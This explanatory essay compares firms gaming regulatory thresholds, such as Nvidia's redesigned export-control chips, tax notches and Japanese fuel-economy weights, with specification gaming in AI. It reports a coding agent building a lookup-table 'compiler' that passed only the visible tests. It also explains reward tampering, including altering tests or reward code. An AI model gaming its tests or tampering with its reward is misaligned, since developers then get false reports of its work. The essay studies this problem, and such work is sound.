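# Regulatory threshold gaming by firms as a model for specification gaming by AI

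## What a legal limit and an AI reward have in common

Regulatory threshold gaming is the practice of designing a product, or the accounts that describe it, to fall just within a legal limit while keeping most of what the regulator hoped to restrict. Specification gaming is the corresponding problem in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores highly on the objective its developers wrote, through behaviour they did not intend. Regulators respond by rewriting the limit and developers by rewriting the objective, but new ways around them tend to appear in both fields. Regulation has a much longer history than AI development, so the record of how firms have responded to it may be a useful model of specification gaming, provided the two really work alike.

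In 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, then offered Chinese customers the A800, which transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control" (carried in The Express Tribune). Fortune (2023) described the A800 and a later chip, the H800, as tailor-made for the Chinese market.

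*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise software with little human help. It asked them to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked, and the researchers held back a second set. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that only looked up the stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between the candidates kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

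### Proxy and intent

Officials in Washington worried that American chips might strengthen China's military. The White House chose to limit chip-to-chip speed, Fortune explains, because fast connections make chips suitable for linking together in data centres and supercomputers. The intent is what a rule's author wants to achieve. The proxy is the measurable quantity that stands in for the intent, and a threshold is a value of the proxy at which legal treatment or reward changes, such as 600 gigabytes per second. In the compiler task, the intent was a working compiler and the proxy was the share of visible tests passed.

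The intent behind a rule is hard to write down in full. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a foolproof description of what is unacceptable could mean listing an exponentially large number of behaviours, and they compare the task to drafting a law without loopholes. Often the person writing the rule could not produce the list even with unlimited time. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that the user of an AI system understands the objective only implicitly, since people can frequently recognise a good result without being able to define it in advance.

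A blanket ban on surprising solutions would not help either, because developers want some of them. Leike and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game of Go in the program's favour. Developers do not want an agent that exploits a bug in the simulator, but they cannot distinguish the two kinds of surprise by the score alone. Regulators face the same problem when a firm meets a limit in an unexpected way, since the new design may be an evasion or good engineering.

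Another advantage of a proxy over an intention is that other people can apply it. Nvidia's engineers could read the limit and know before production which chips the company could sell. Training an AI similarly requires a number that a program can compute thousands of times without anyone having to explain what they meant. The same clarity makes it possible to design to the limit.

Developers commonly put their proxy to work through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task. A verifier, the program or model that checks the work, assigns each attempt a score called the reward; it may be a set of tests, or a second model that has learned to predict how people would rate an answer. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large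 Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used a version that compares attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt receives an "advantage", A = R − mean(R), where R is its own reward and mean(R) is the average for the group. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first gets +0.75 and becomes more likely, while the others get −0.25 each and become less so. The arithmetic takes no account of how the first attempt earned its point. If it was a lookup table, the model is now more likely to write lookup tables. (In the compiler experiment the score chose between finished programs and left the model itself unchanged, but the selection favoured the same thing.)

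### The correspondence, part by part

| Regulation | AI development | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer | States a proxy for an intent that nobody can fully write down |
| Firm | Model | Produces the designs or answers that meet the proxy |
| Rule, such as the 600 GB/s limit | Reward, such as a point for each test passed | Attaches consequences to the proxy |
| Inspection | Verifier | Establishes where a product or an answer stands on the proxy |
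| Amendment, such as a revised export rule | Patch, such as an extra test | Closes a known exploit |

The comparison in the third row is less exact than it looks. According to Bengio and colleagues, a corporation's reward is profit, and the law matters to it only because breaking the law may bring a fine or a forced closure. A firm can therefore pay the fine, leave the market or decide that the restricted product is not worth the trouble. A model in training has no separate profit to weigh against its reward, which is one of several reasons to ask how far the comparison holds.

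The last row covers more than one kind of repair. The chip case shows the simplest kind, in which the government changed the proxy. In 2023 the US extended its restrictions to chips above a certain performance level, which effectively barred both the A800 and the H800, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. In AI, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which the developer has to revise, from flaws in the training environment, where the scoring may be reasonable but a bug or an omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. Developers repair environment flaws by fixing the bug or enforcing a constraint that everyone had taken for granted. A regulator faces much the same choice between redefining the limit and tightening the conditions under which inspectors measure. The boundary is fuzzy in both fields,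 because the scoring and the conditions together make up the task.

### Four responses to a rule

Suppose a permit caps the concentration of a pollutant in a factory's waste water. The owner has four ways to respond:

- Honest compliance meets the proxy by doing what the regulator wanted. The owner installs a filter.
- Use of a gap in the wording meets the proxy as written and defeats its purpose. The owner adds clean water, which lowers the concentration and leaves the amount of pollutant unchanged.
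- Deception of the measurement makes the reading differ from the truth. The owner runs the filter only on days when an inspector takes samples.
- Influence over the rule itself moves the standard. The owner lobbies for a higher cap.

AI researchers have terms for the last three, but they divide them differently. Leike and colleagues divide "reward hacking" into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function that rewards something the developer did not want. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. They write that it could interfere with the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that implements it, or the computer memory that holds the result. Their example in 2018 was the video game Super Mario World. A player can run arbitrary code from inside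 the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. They called such cases somewhat contrived.

Coding agents have made the distinction between gaming and tampering more commonplace. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the shortcuts open to an agent that repairs software. One is to write code that fits only the visible tests, keyed to their sample inputs or file names, which is gaming. Another is to alter the tests or their expected outputs, which is tampering. Leike and colleagues observed that a more accurate reward deals with gaming, whereas tampering calls for software and hardware that the agent cannot interfere with.

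Bengio and colleagues use the example of a bear to explain tampering. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but an adult grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish. They compare this to a company that seeks to influence the legal process directly.

Whether a response counts as gaming or tampering does not determine whether it is lawful. Diluting the waste water may be legal and lobbying usually is, while filtering only for the inspector is fraud. The lookup-table compiler counts as reward gaming because it left the tests alone. But it worked by recognising the test programs and did nothing useful with any others. That makes it more like the factory that filters on sampling days than like the A800, a chip that stays under the limit wherever a customer installs it. Anyone comparing firms with models has to specify which response they mean, or they will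 match a legal redesign with something closer to cheating on a test.

Papers use the broader terms differently. *AI Finds A Way* treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn during training, and studies specification gaming in deployment. The narrower usage is more helpful here, with "specification gaming" as the general term and "reward hacking" for cases where the exploited objective is a training reward.

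### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement about failing proxies, began as a joke about monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a stable statistical relation among the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it manage the money supply through interest rates. The new policy began in 1971, and by 1973 the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits.

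Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) attributes much of the failure to the change of policy. Banks that were newly free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed. Critics at the time blamed lax policy instead. Goodhart also noticed that similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always involved the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He put the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. According to the original wording given in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

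None of this required anyone to game a rule. The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, a 1986 lecture by its governor, reported that only two of the previous six annual targets for broad money had been met, one of them after the government raised the target range. The governor blamed the end of lending and exchange controls and the competition that followed between banks and building societies. He added that any precise definition of money draws "an arbitrary dividing line across a virtual continuum of financial assets", a difficulty familiar to anyone who has to set a threshold.

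The popular form of the law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits this restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who followed an earlier paper by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* is about the auditing of British universities. Her version applies the law to people whose performance is being measured rather than to a relation between economic quantities, which brings it much closer to the situation of firms under regulation.

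Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They distinguish a desired objective, A, that is hard to formalise from a practical approximation, B. Working towards B improves A at first, but past some point further gains in B come with losses in A. A stronger optimiser can go further past that point, so on this account the problem grows with capability. The compiler run roughly fits this pattern, since the hidden score fell from 43 to zero when the score on the visible tests rose from 53 to 97 per cent.

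Goodhart's law is weaker support for comparing firms with models than its fame suggests, because it describes an outcome but not its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their paper because several distinct failures go by that name, so two cases can both be instances of the law and have little else in common.

### Who has compared firms with AI, and why

Early AI safety work drew on the law but paid little attention to firms. In 2018, Leike and colleagues used a company as a model of supervision, in which managers judge only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and the whole organisation can do work that no single person could evaluate. The following year, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield drew on research on contracts, which Bengio and colleagues cite to support the point that nobody can write a complete specification.

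Bengio and colleagues draw the most direct comparison with corporate misconduct. Society intends corporations to maximise profit while obeying the law. In practice, a corporation may look for loopholes, as when a large team of lawyers arranges legal tax avoidance, or it may break the law in ways that nobody can detect. They equate this abuse of loopholes with reward hacking. They use the analogy to explain how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong, as a small step in a long argument for building AI systems that do not pursue goals at all. That argument does not require evidence about how corporations behave, and they do not offer any.

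The similarity between regulations and reward functions matters more to Liu and colleagues, because their experiment depends on it. They describe regulations as structurally similar to reward functions, with measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and an intent that the text only partly specifies. If that is right, a regulation can serve as a training environment, and they built 72 simulated ones to test whether a model under ordinary reward pressure would discover the loopholes. They are concerned more with what AI might do to the law than with using the law to understand AI.

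*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) models the problem from the regulator's side. Firms learn where a legal boundary lies, copy one another's profitable strategies and cluster just inside it. The regulator detects this and responds, and the firms start searching again. Much the same description would fit a developer patching a reward. The model is meant only to describe a mechanism, and the paper does not estimate what happens in any actual jurisdiction.

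These works show that the comparison is natural and, in places, useful. Whether a developer should rely on it depends on three further questions. Do firms and trained models find exploits by the same mechanism? Do the two cycles of patching behave alike, especially in displacement, where a patch closes one exploit and the firm or model moves to another? What has ended such a cycle in either field?

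## Why firms gather just below a threshold

A legal threshold gives some firms a reason to stop short of the size or performance they would otherwise choose. When many firms do this, the result is bunching, an excess of firms or products just on the favourable side of the threshold, often with a shortage on the other side. Economists have studied bunching most closely in taxation, where records cover millions of people, but a short model explains the basic incentive for any limit.

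### A simple model

Suppose a firm chooses a quantity q, such as its number of employees or the speed of its chips, and earns aq − q²/2. Here a is the firm's type, which is higher for firms with more to gain from a large q. Without any rule, the firm does best at q = a, where it earns a²/2. At any other q it earns (a − q)²/2 less, so the loss is small near q = a and grows increasingly fast as q moves away.

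Now suppose a regulator imposes a fixed cost F on every firm with q above a threshold T. Firms of type T or lower are unaffected. A firm of a higher type can keep q = a and pay F, or it can cut back to T and lose (a − T)²/2 in profit. It cuts back when the lost profit is less than F, which is true when a lies between T and T + √(2F).

If T = 100 and F = 50, then √(2F) = 10. A firm of type 106 would lose 18 by cutting back to 100 and 50 by staying where it is, so it cuts back. A firm of type 112 would lose 72 by cutting back, so it pays the 50 instead. All firms of types 100 to 110 end up at 100, leaving none between 100 and 110.

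Economists call a threshold like this one, where the total cost jumps, a notch. At a kink, only the cost of each extra unit changes. Suppose the regulator replaces the fixed cost with a charge of t for each unit above T. Each of those units is then worth t less to the firm, so above the threshold it does best at q = a − t. This is higher than T only if a is higher than T + t, so types between T and T + t stop at T. With t = 5, a firm at q = 110 would pay 50, the same as under the notch, but only types 100 to 105 bunch at the threshold. The empty range above the threshold disappears. A firm of type 106, for example, now chooses 101.

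| Firm's type | Choice with no rule | Choice with a fixed cost of 50 above 100 | Choice with a charge of 5 per unit above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 103 | 103 | 100 | 100 |
| 106 | 106 | 100 | 101 |
| 109 | 109 | 100 | 104 |
| 112 | 112 | 112 | 107 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 115 |

The charge affects more firms than the fixed cost does, because it shrinks every firm above the threshold, including those far too large to consider stopping at 100. Still, many regulatory limits are notches. The 600-gigabyte limit on chips was one, because a chip just under it was not restricted at all.

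### How economists measure bunching

Nobody can observe a firm's type, so economists have to infer what it would have done without the rule. The standard method for notches comes from Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, a study of income tax in Pakistan. It has five steps:

1. Sort the taxpayers or firms into narrow bins by size, and count the number in each.
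2. Set aside the bins around the threshold, where the rule may have changed people's choices.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. The curve is the counterfactual, an estimate of what the distribution would look like without the threshold.
4. Compare the actual counts with the curve. The surplus below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall above it is the missing mass.
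5. Adjust the upper end of the gap until the two are equal, because everyone who bunched must have come from somewhere above.

Economists can use this result to estimate a rule's hidden cost. In the simple model, if there are normally ten firms at each unit of size, the notch moves the 100 firms between 100 and 110 down to the threshold. An economist who finds this surplus of 100 firms can divide it by the normal ten per unit and conclude that firms came from as far as ten units above the threshold. That distance equals √(2F), so the hidden cost F must be 50.

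Real firms and taxpayers are less consistent. Suppose 40 per cent of those who would gain by moving fail to do so. The surplus is then only 60 firms, and the same calculation would put F at 18. But the 40 firms that did not move appear in a range that should be empty, so the economist can divide the observed bunching by the share that responded, 0.6, to recover the full surplus of 100 firms and the correct F. A kink leaves no empty range, so economists cannot make this correction there.

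The method assumes that the distribution would have been smooth without the rule. Round numbers are a problem because governments tend to put thresholds there and people tend to report them. About 60 per cent of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees. Kleven and Waseem therefore analysed the remaining taxpayers separately. For the full sample, they estimated how much rounding to expect at a threshold from the surplus at similar round numbers without one.

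### Strong incentives and slow responses

Pakistan's income tax schedule applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose at each bracket. A self-employed person whose income rose from 500,000 rupees to 500,001 owed an extra 12,500 rupees in tax. Anyone earning slightly above the threshold could have taken home more by working less.

Mazhar Waseem's thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), gives the fullest figures. Waseem used about 4 million tax returns for 2006 to 2009 and found bunching below every notch. At the four upper notches he examined for the self-employed, the surplus of taxpayers below the notch was 1.7 to 5.5 times the normal height of the distribution. Yet 51 to 86 per cent of the people expected in the range just above these notches were still there, losing money. Among wage earners the figure was about 90 per cent.

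Some taxpayers in the money-losing ranges had probably misunderstood the schedule. Roughly 15 to 30 per cent of them calculated a tax bill that did not match their stated income, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those just below a notch. Almost everyone left these ranges within three years, although newcomers partly replaced them, and the overall share declined faster among people who filed every year. The amount of bunching soon after a government introduces a threshold may therefore poorly predict the amount later.

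Waseem also estimated how much people's incomes responded to tax after allowing for these mistakes. His lower estimates mostly imply that if people kept 10 per cent more of each additional rupee, they would report only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent more income. Notches still produced large bunching because the penalty for crossing one was so severe.

A 2008 reform allowed a direct comparison between notches and kinks. Wage earners could now choose between the old kind of schedule and one in which tax rose gradually from each cutoff, so anyone who chose the cheaper option faced kinks instead of notches. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, found that bunching disappeared at the old notches, except for a small surplus at 500,000 rupees, where crossing the line still meant having to file a return. The new kinks produced little bunching, none of it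 statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that the jumps caused the bunching. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to a kink they understand, because the new system was very complicated. About 20 per cent of the wage earners who would have paid less under the gradual schedule still calculated their tax using the old one.

### Real changes and false reports

Bunching shows that the threshold affects the recorded number, but not whether it affects anything else. A shopkeeper whose reported sales are just under a tax notch may have closed early in the last month of the year or left some sales off the return, and the data would look the same either way.

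A second source of data sometimes helps show how much of a response is real. Employers in Pakistan reported wages separately from their workers' tax returns, and the surplus in the employers' figures was about two-thirds the size of the surplus in taxable income. Kleven and Waseem took this to suggest that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. They had no similar check for the self-employed, who bunched much more.

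In another chapter of the thesis, written with four co-authors, Waseem examined a case where false reporting probably accounts for most of the bunching. Large Pakistani companies paid either 35 per cent of their profit or 0.5 per cent of their turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts were equal when profit was 1.43 per cent of turnover. A company above that point could reduce its tax by exaggerating its costs. Once its reported profit fell to 1.43 per cent of turnover, further exaggeration gained it nothing, because its tax then depended on turnover.

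Companies gathered at 1.43 per cent, with a surplus 4.4 times the normal height. The surplus vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax. In 2010 the government set the turnover rate at 1 per cent, which moved the point of equality to 2.86 per cent, and companies gathered there instead. Real changes in production could explain the original surplus only if a 1 per cent change in what companies kept from an extra unit of output changed their output by 133 per cent. Waseem and his colleagues concluded that the companies were mainly adjusting the costs they claimed.

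This threshold was a kink, and it produced far more bunching than the kinks that wage earners faced after 2008. One reason may be that the proxy was cheaper to move. Suppose, in the model, that moving away from its ideal q costs a firm only a quarter as much as before, perhaps because it can change the figure on a form without changing the business. The range of types that bunch then widens from 100–110 to 100–120 at the notch, and from 100–105 to 100–120 at the kink. A gradual charge can therefore lose much of its advantage when firms can move the proxy cheaply.

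French employment law is harder to judge. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee, and report its employment contracts to the authorities every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what such duties cost.

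They had a better guide to the counterfactual than a fitted curve. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. Among French manufacturers there was a bulge just below 50 employees and then a sparse stretch up to about 58. Beyond that the power law resumed, but at a lower level. As in the last column of the table, a shift among firms well above the threshold points to a cost that grows with size, and they put it at the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. (The model also produced a negative fixed cost, worth about 94 per cent of one worker's wage. They suggest that compulsory record-keeping may help firms to run more efficiently, but it is an odd result.)

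Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains much of the clustering just below the threshold. Hiding a worker is harder than hiding income, and France had 2,190 labour inspectors in 2009. Firms just below the threshold also behaved as if they were short of staff. Their employees worked around 1,710 hours a year, compared with an expected 1,650, and investment per worker was unusually high.

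The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was less clear, however, in a second dataset, built from payroll declarations, than in the headcounts that firms gave the tax authorities. Under-reporting on tax forms could explain the difference, but so could the different ways of counting employees. Firms might also split into subsidiaries of fewer than 50 people. The drop was less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues added subsidiaries together, which suggests that some did, but independent firms also bunched below 50.

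These possibilities matter because a firm can stay just below a threshold without gaming it. A company that really stays at 49 employees has chosen not to become the kind of firm the law covers, but a company of 90 that splits in two avoids the law's duties while keeping the scale that triggered them.

Under British value-added tax (VAT), some firms want to be on the regulated side of the threshold. A business must register once its turnover passes a set level. Registered businesses charge VAT on their sales and can reclaim the VAT on their purchases. Using records from 2004 to 2014, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that firms bunched below the threshold, yet almost half of the businesses under it registered voluntarily.

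Whether a business gains from registering depends on who its customers are and what it buys. A hairdresser has few purchases on which to reclaim tax, and its customers cannot reclaim the tax it charges. A company that supplies parts to other registered businesses can reclaim the tax on its materials, and its customers can reclaim the tax they pay. An earlier version of the paper, *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), reported stronger bunching among businesses that sold more to consumers and used fewer inputs. It also found suggestive evidence that businesses stayed below the threshold by under-reporting their sales. In the model's terms, F is negative for many firms, so an average over all firms would understate how strongly the threshold affects the rest.

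### Cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel-economy rules led manufacturers to make an unwanted change to the product itself by adding weight to cars. The target fell in steps as a car's weight increased. Suppose cars under 1,000 kilograms must travel 20 kilometres on a litre of fuel and all others only 18. A 990-kilogram car that manages 18.5 fails. If its maker adds 10 kilograms, it passes, even though the extra weight makes it burn slightly more fuel.

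The favourable side of such a threshold is the upper one. Manufacturers had a strong incentive to add weight until a car reached the next step and none to go further, according to a summary in the *Working Papers* of E2e, a group of energy-efficiency researchers. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) used the resulting bunching to show that cars became heavier in response to the rules. Their data covered ten years and two changes in the regulations. They also compared cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012, after the government had introduced a subsidy for beating the target. A manufacturer could earn the subsidy by improving a car's fuel economy or by making the car heavier.

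In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that about 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles were at the weight thresholds. They estimated the harm from the added weight, including the greater danger that heavy cars pose to other people in a crash, at $1,500 for each affected car sold, or $700 million a year.

The Japanese case is the closest of these to specification gaming. The regulator wanted cars that used less fuel and included weight only to avoid setting impossible targets for large vehicles. Adding weight then became cheaper than improving fuel economy. The French and Pakistani thresholds mostly led people to do or report less of something, whereas the Japanese rule rewarded manufacturers for working against its purpose.

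### Thresholds in AI law

Laws on advanced AI also use thresholds, based mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

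These thresholds are notches, so the model predicts some bunching, but probably over a narrow range. A developer that plans to exceed the compute threshold by 5 per cent might well trim its training run, particularly since developers set their computing budgets in advance and can hit a target precisely. A developer that plans to use five times the threshold would give up too much by stopping there. Cutting revenue to $499 million to avoid publishing a safety framework would make sense for very few companies.

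Computation is also a proxy that developers can lower without giving up much capability. They can select better training data, or let a smaller model do more computation each time it answers a question. The laws address some of this. California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning, and it includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so developers can't use the French strategy of splitting the firm. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, so a developer that stays just under it cannot be sure of avoiding designation.

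The method that detected bunching in 4 million Pakistani tax returns is of little use here. Few companies train models near these thresholds, and a cluster of two or three models below a line could easily be chance. A company's internal plans would be much better evidence, especially if they record that it shortened a training run to stay under 10²⁵ operations.

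## AI chips and US export limits: a cycle of rule and redesign

Bunching shows how firms respond to a fixed threshold, but regulators often move a threshold once they see the response. The American banking economist Edward Kane called this cycle the "regulatory dialectic" in work from the late 1970s on. A rule burdens firms, they find a way to avoid it, and the regulator writes a new rule, which they then try to avoid. Kane took the pattern from Hegelian philosophy, in which a thesis provokes an antithesis and the conflict produces a synthesis.

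Kane also argued that avoiders usually move faster than regulators. A firm profits as soon as it finds a way round a rule, so it has a reason to hurry. A regulator has to notice the avoidance, agree on a remedy and put it into law, and its officials earn nothing extra by finishing early.

Bank capital rules are a good example. Basel I, a 1988 agreement among the banking regulators of the main industrial countries, required banks to have capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. A promise to lend to a company counted at half its value if it lasted more than a year, and otherwise at zero. A $100 million promise required $4 million of capital (100 × 0.5 × 0.08) if it ran for 366 days and none if it ran for 364. Banks sold 364-day promises and renewed them every year.

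Basel II, published in 2004, counted the short promises at 20 per cent, which brought the requirement to $1.6 million. The regulators did not agree until 2017 on a single weight of 40 per cent for most promises, whatever their length. Banks could gain the advantage just by changing a date in a contract, but the regulators took 16 years to reduce it and 29 to agree to remove it.

American limits on AI chips have changed much faster, and anyone can compare the chips' published specifications with the rules. Some changes closed gaps that companies were using. Others came because the government changed its mind about what China should be allowed to buy.

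| Date | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limit on chips with both fast processing and fast links | Original rule |
| October 2023 | New limits on total performance and performance density | Closed a gap |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Closed a gap |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Loosened policy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Loosened policy |
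| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Closed a gap |

### Round one: slower links

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its processing score was at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992.

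The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that met just one. The A800 kept the A100's full processing score but had links too slow to meet the other condition. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

The link limit was a reasonable proxy for how useful a chip was for training, since chips that share the work must constantly exchange results. But programmers can have chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The model's technical report describes setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. That left fewer units for calculation, but DeepSeek still produced one of the strongest models of its time.

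News of the A800 appeared about a month after the rule. Nvidia had been preparing for longer, because the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100, and any future chip matching its processing and link speeds, would need a licence. The government took a year to respond to the redesign. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the US blocked it.

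### Round two: the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link limit and relied on two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is essentially the old processing score. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into an equally powerful system.

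For chips designed for data centres, the limits formed two tiers:

- A chip needed a licence, which the government would normally refuse for China, if its TPP was at least 4,800. The same applied if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A less powerful chip could go to China if the exporter notified the government first and the government did not object. This tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

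Chips below both tiers were free of these limits. On 9 November, 23 days after the government announced the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described three new Nvidia chips of this kind, the H20, L20 and L2, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. They reported that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. They had previously thought the rule closed every conceivable loophole.

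Nvidia rated the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP was 296 × 8 = 2,368. The 16-bit figures give the same result (148 × 16 = 2,368), because the chip performs half as many operations, each with twice as many bits. The chip's area was 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The figures for the other chips are below, with the banned H800 for comparison.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Limit it stayed under |
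|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | None |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each chip stayed just below a different limit. The H20 was 1.3 per cent under its own. (It is easy to get these scores wrong. Chip makers often advertise a speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and that speed can be twice as high. The rule uses the ordinary speed. Doubling the H20's figure would give it a TPP of 4,736 and put it in the notification tier.)

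The density measure also favoured the H20. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but greatly reduced how much arithmetic it could do. The whole area still counted, so the density fell in proportion to the TPP. Because the rules no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the A800.

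### What the second rule did not measure

The H20 has 85 per cent less processing performance than the H100. That is a large loss for training a model, and IFP accepts that the chip is not particularly fast at it. But IFP puts the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the H100 for inference, which means running a model after training. The H20 is faster at inference because it has more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory, which the rule did not limit.

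A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory and do about two operations with each. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte apiece, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations per token.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |
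| Time to read 70 gigabytes (milliseconds) | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Time for 140 billion operations (milliseconds) | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Maximum tokens per second for one user | 57 | 48 |

The arithmetic takes so little time that doing it seven times more slowly hardly matters. The H20 comes out 19 per cent faster because it reads memory 19 per cent faster. Both IFP and Patel and colleagues give a figure close to this.

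The H20 has this advantage only for some work, and is much worse than the H100 for the rest. A data centre can serve many users together, reading each parameter once and applying it to all their requests, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the time. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long prompts also favour the H100, because a chip can process all the words in a prompt at once.

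The omission became more important after the government wrote the rule. IFP explains that the controls date from a time when inference played little part in developing advanced models. Developers later began using it to generate training data and the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also gave better answers when they generated more text before replying. The H20, which was good at inference, therefore became useful for building models as well as running them, without Nvidia having to change it.

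In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips. IFP pointed out that the controls covered memory sold separately, but a company could still export the same memory attached to an H20. It suggested either restricting chips that contain controlled memory or making memory bandwidth one of the limits.

### "The very next day"

By December 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was frustrated with redesigned chips. *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reports her warning to companies at a defence conference in California: if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and it enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She also wanted to tell firms the intent of the controls, not just the cut-off.

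Nvidia had defended the A800 a year earlier as meeting the government's "clear test", and this defense has some merit. Chip companies commit money to a design long before they sell it, and they cannot rely on published limits when they plan if the government can ban a chip that meets all of them. But a government that never bans such a chip has to rely on having chosen the right measurements. Whether this kind of redesign counts as gaming is a separate question.

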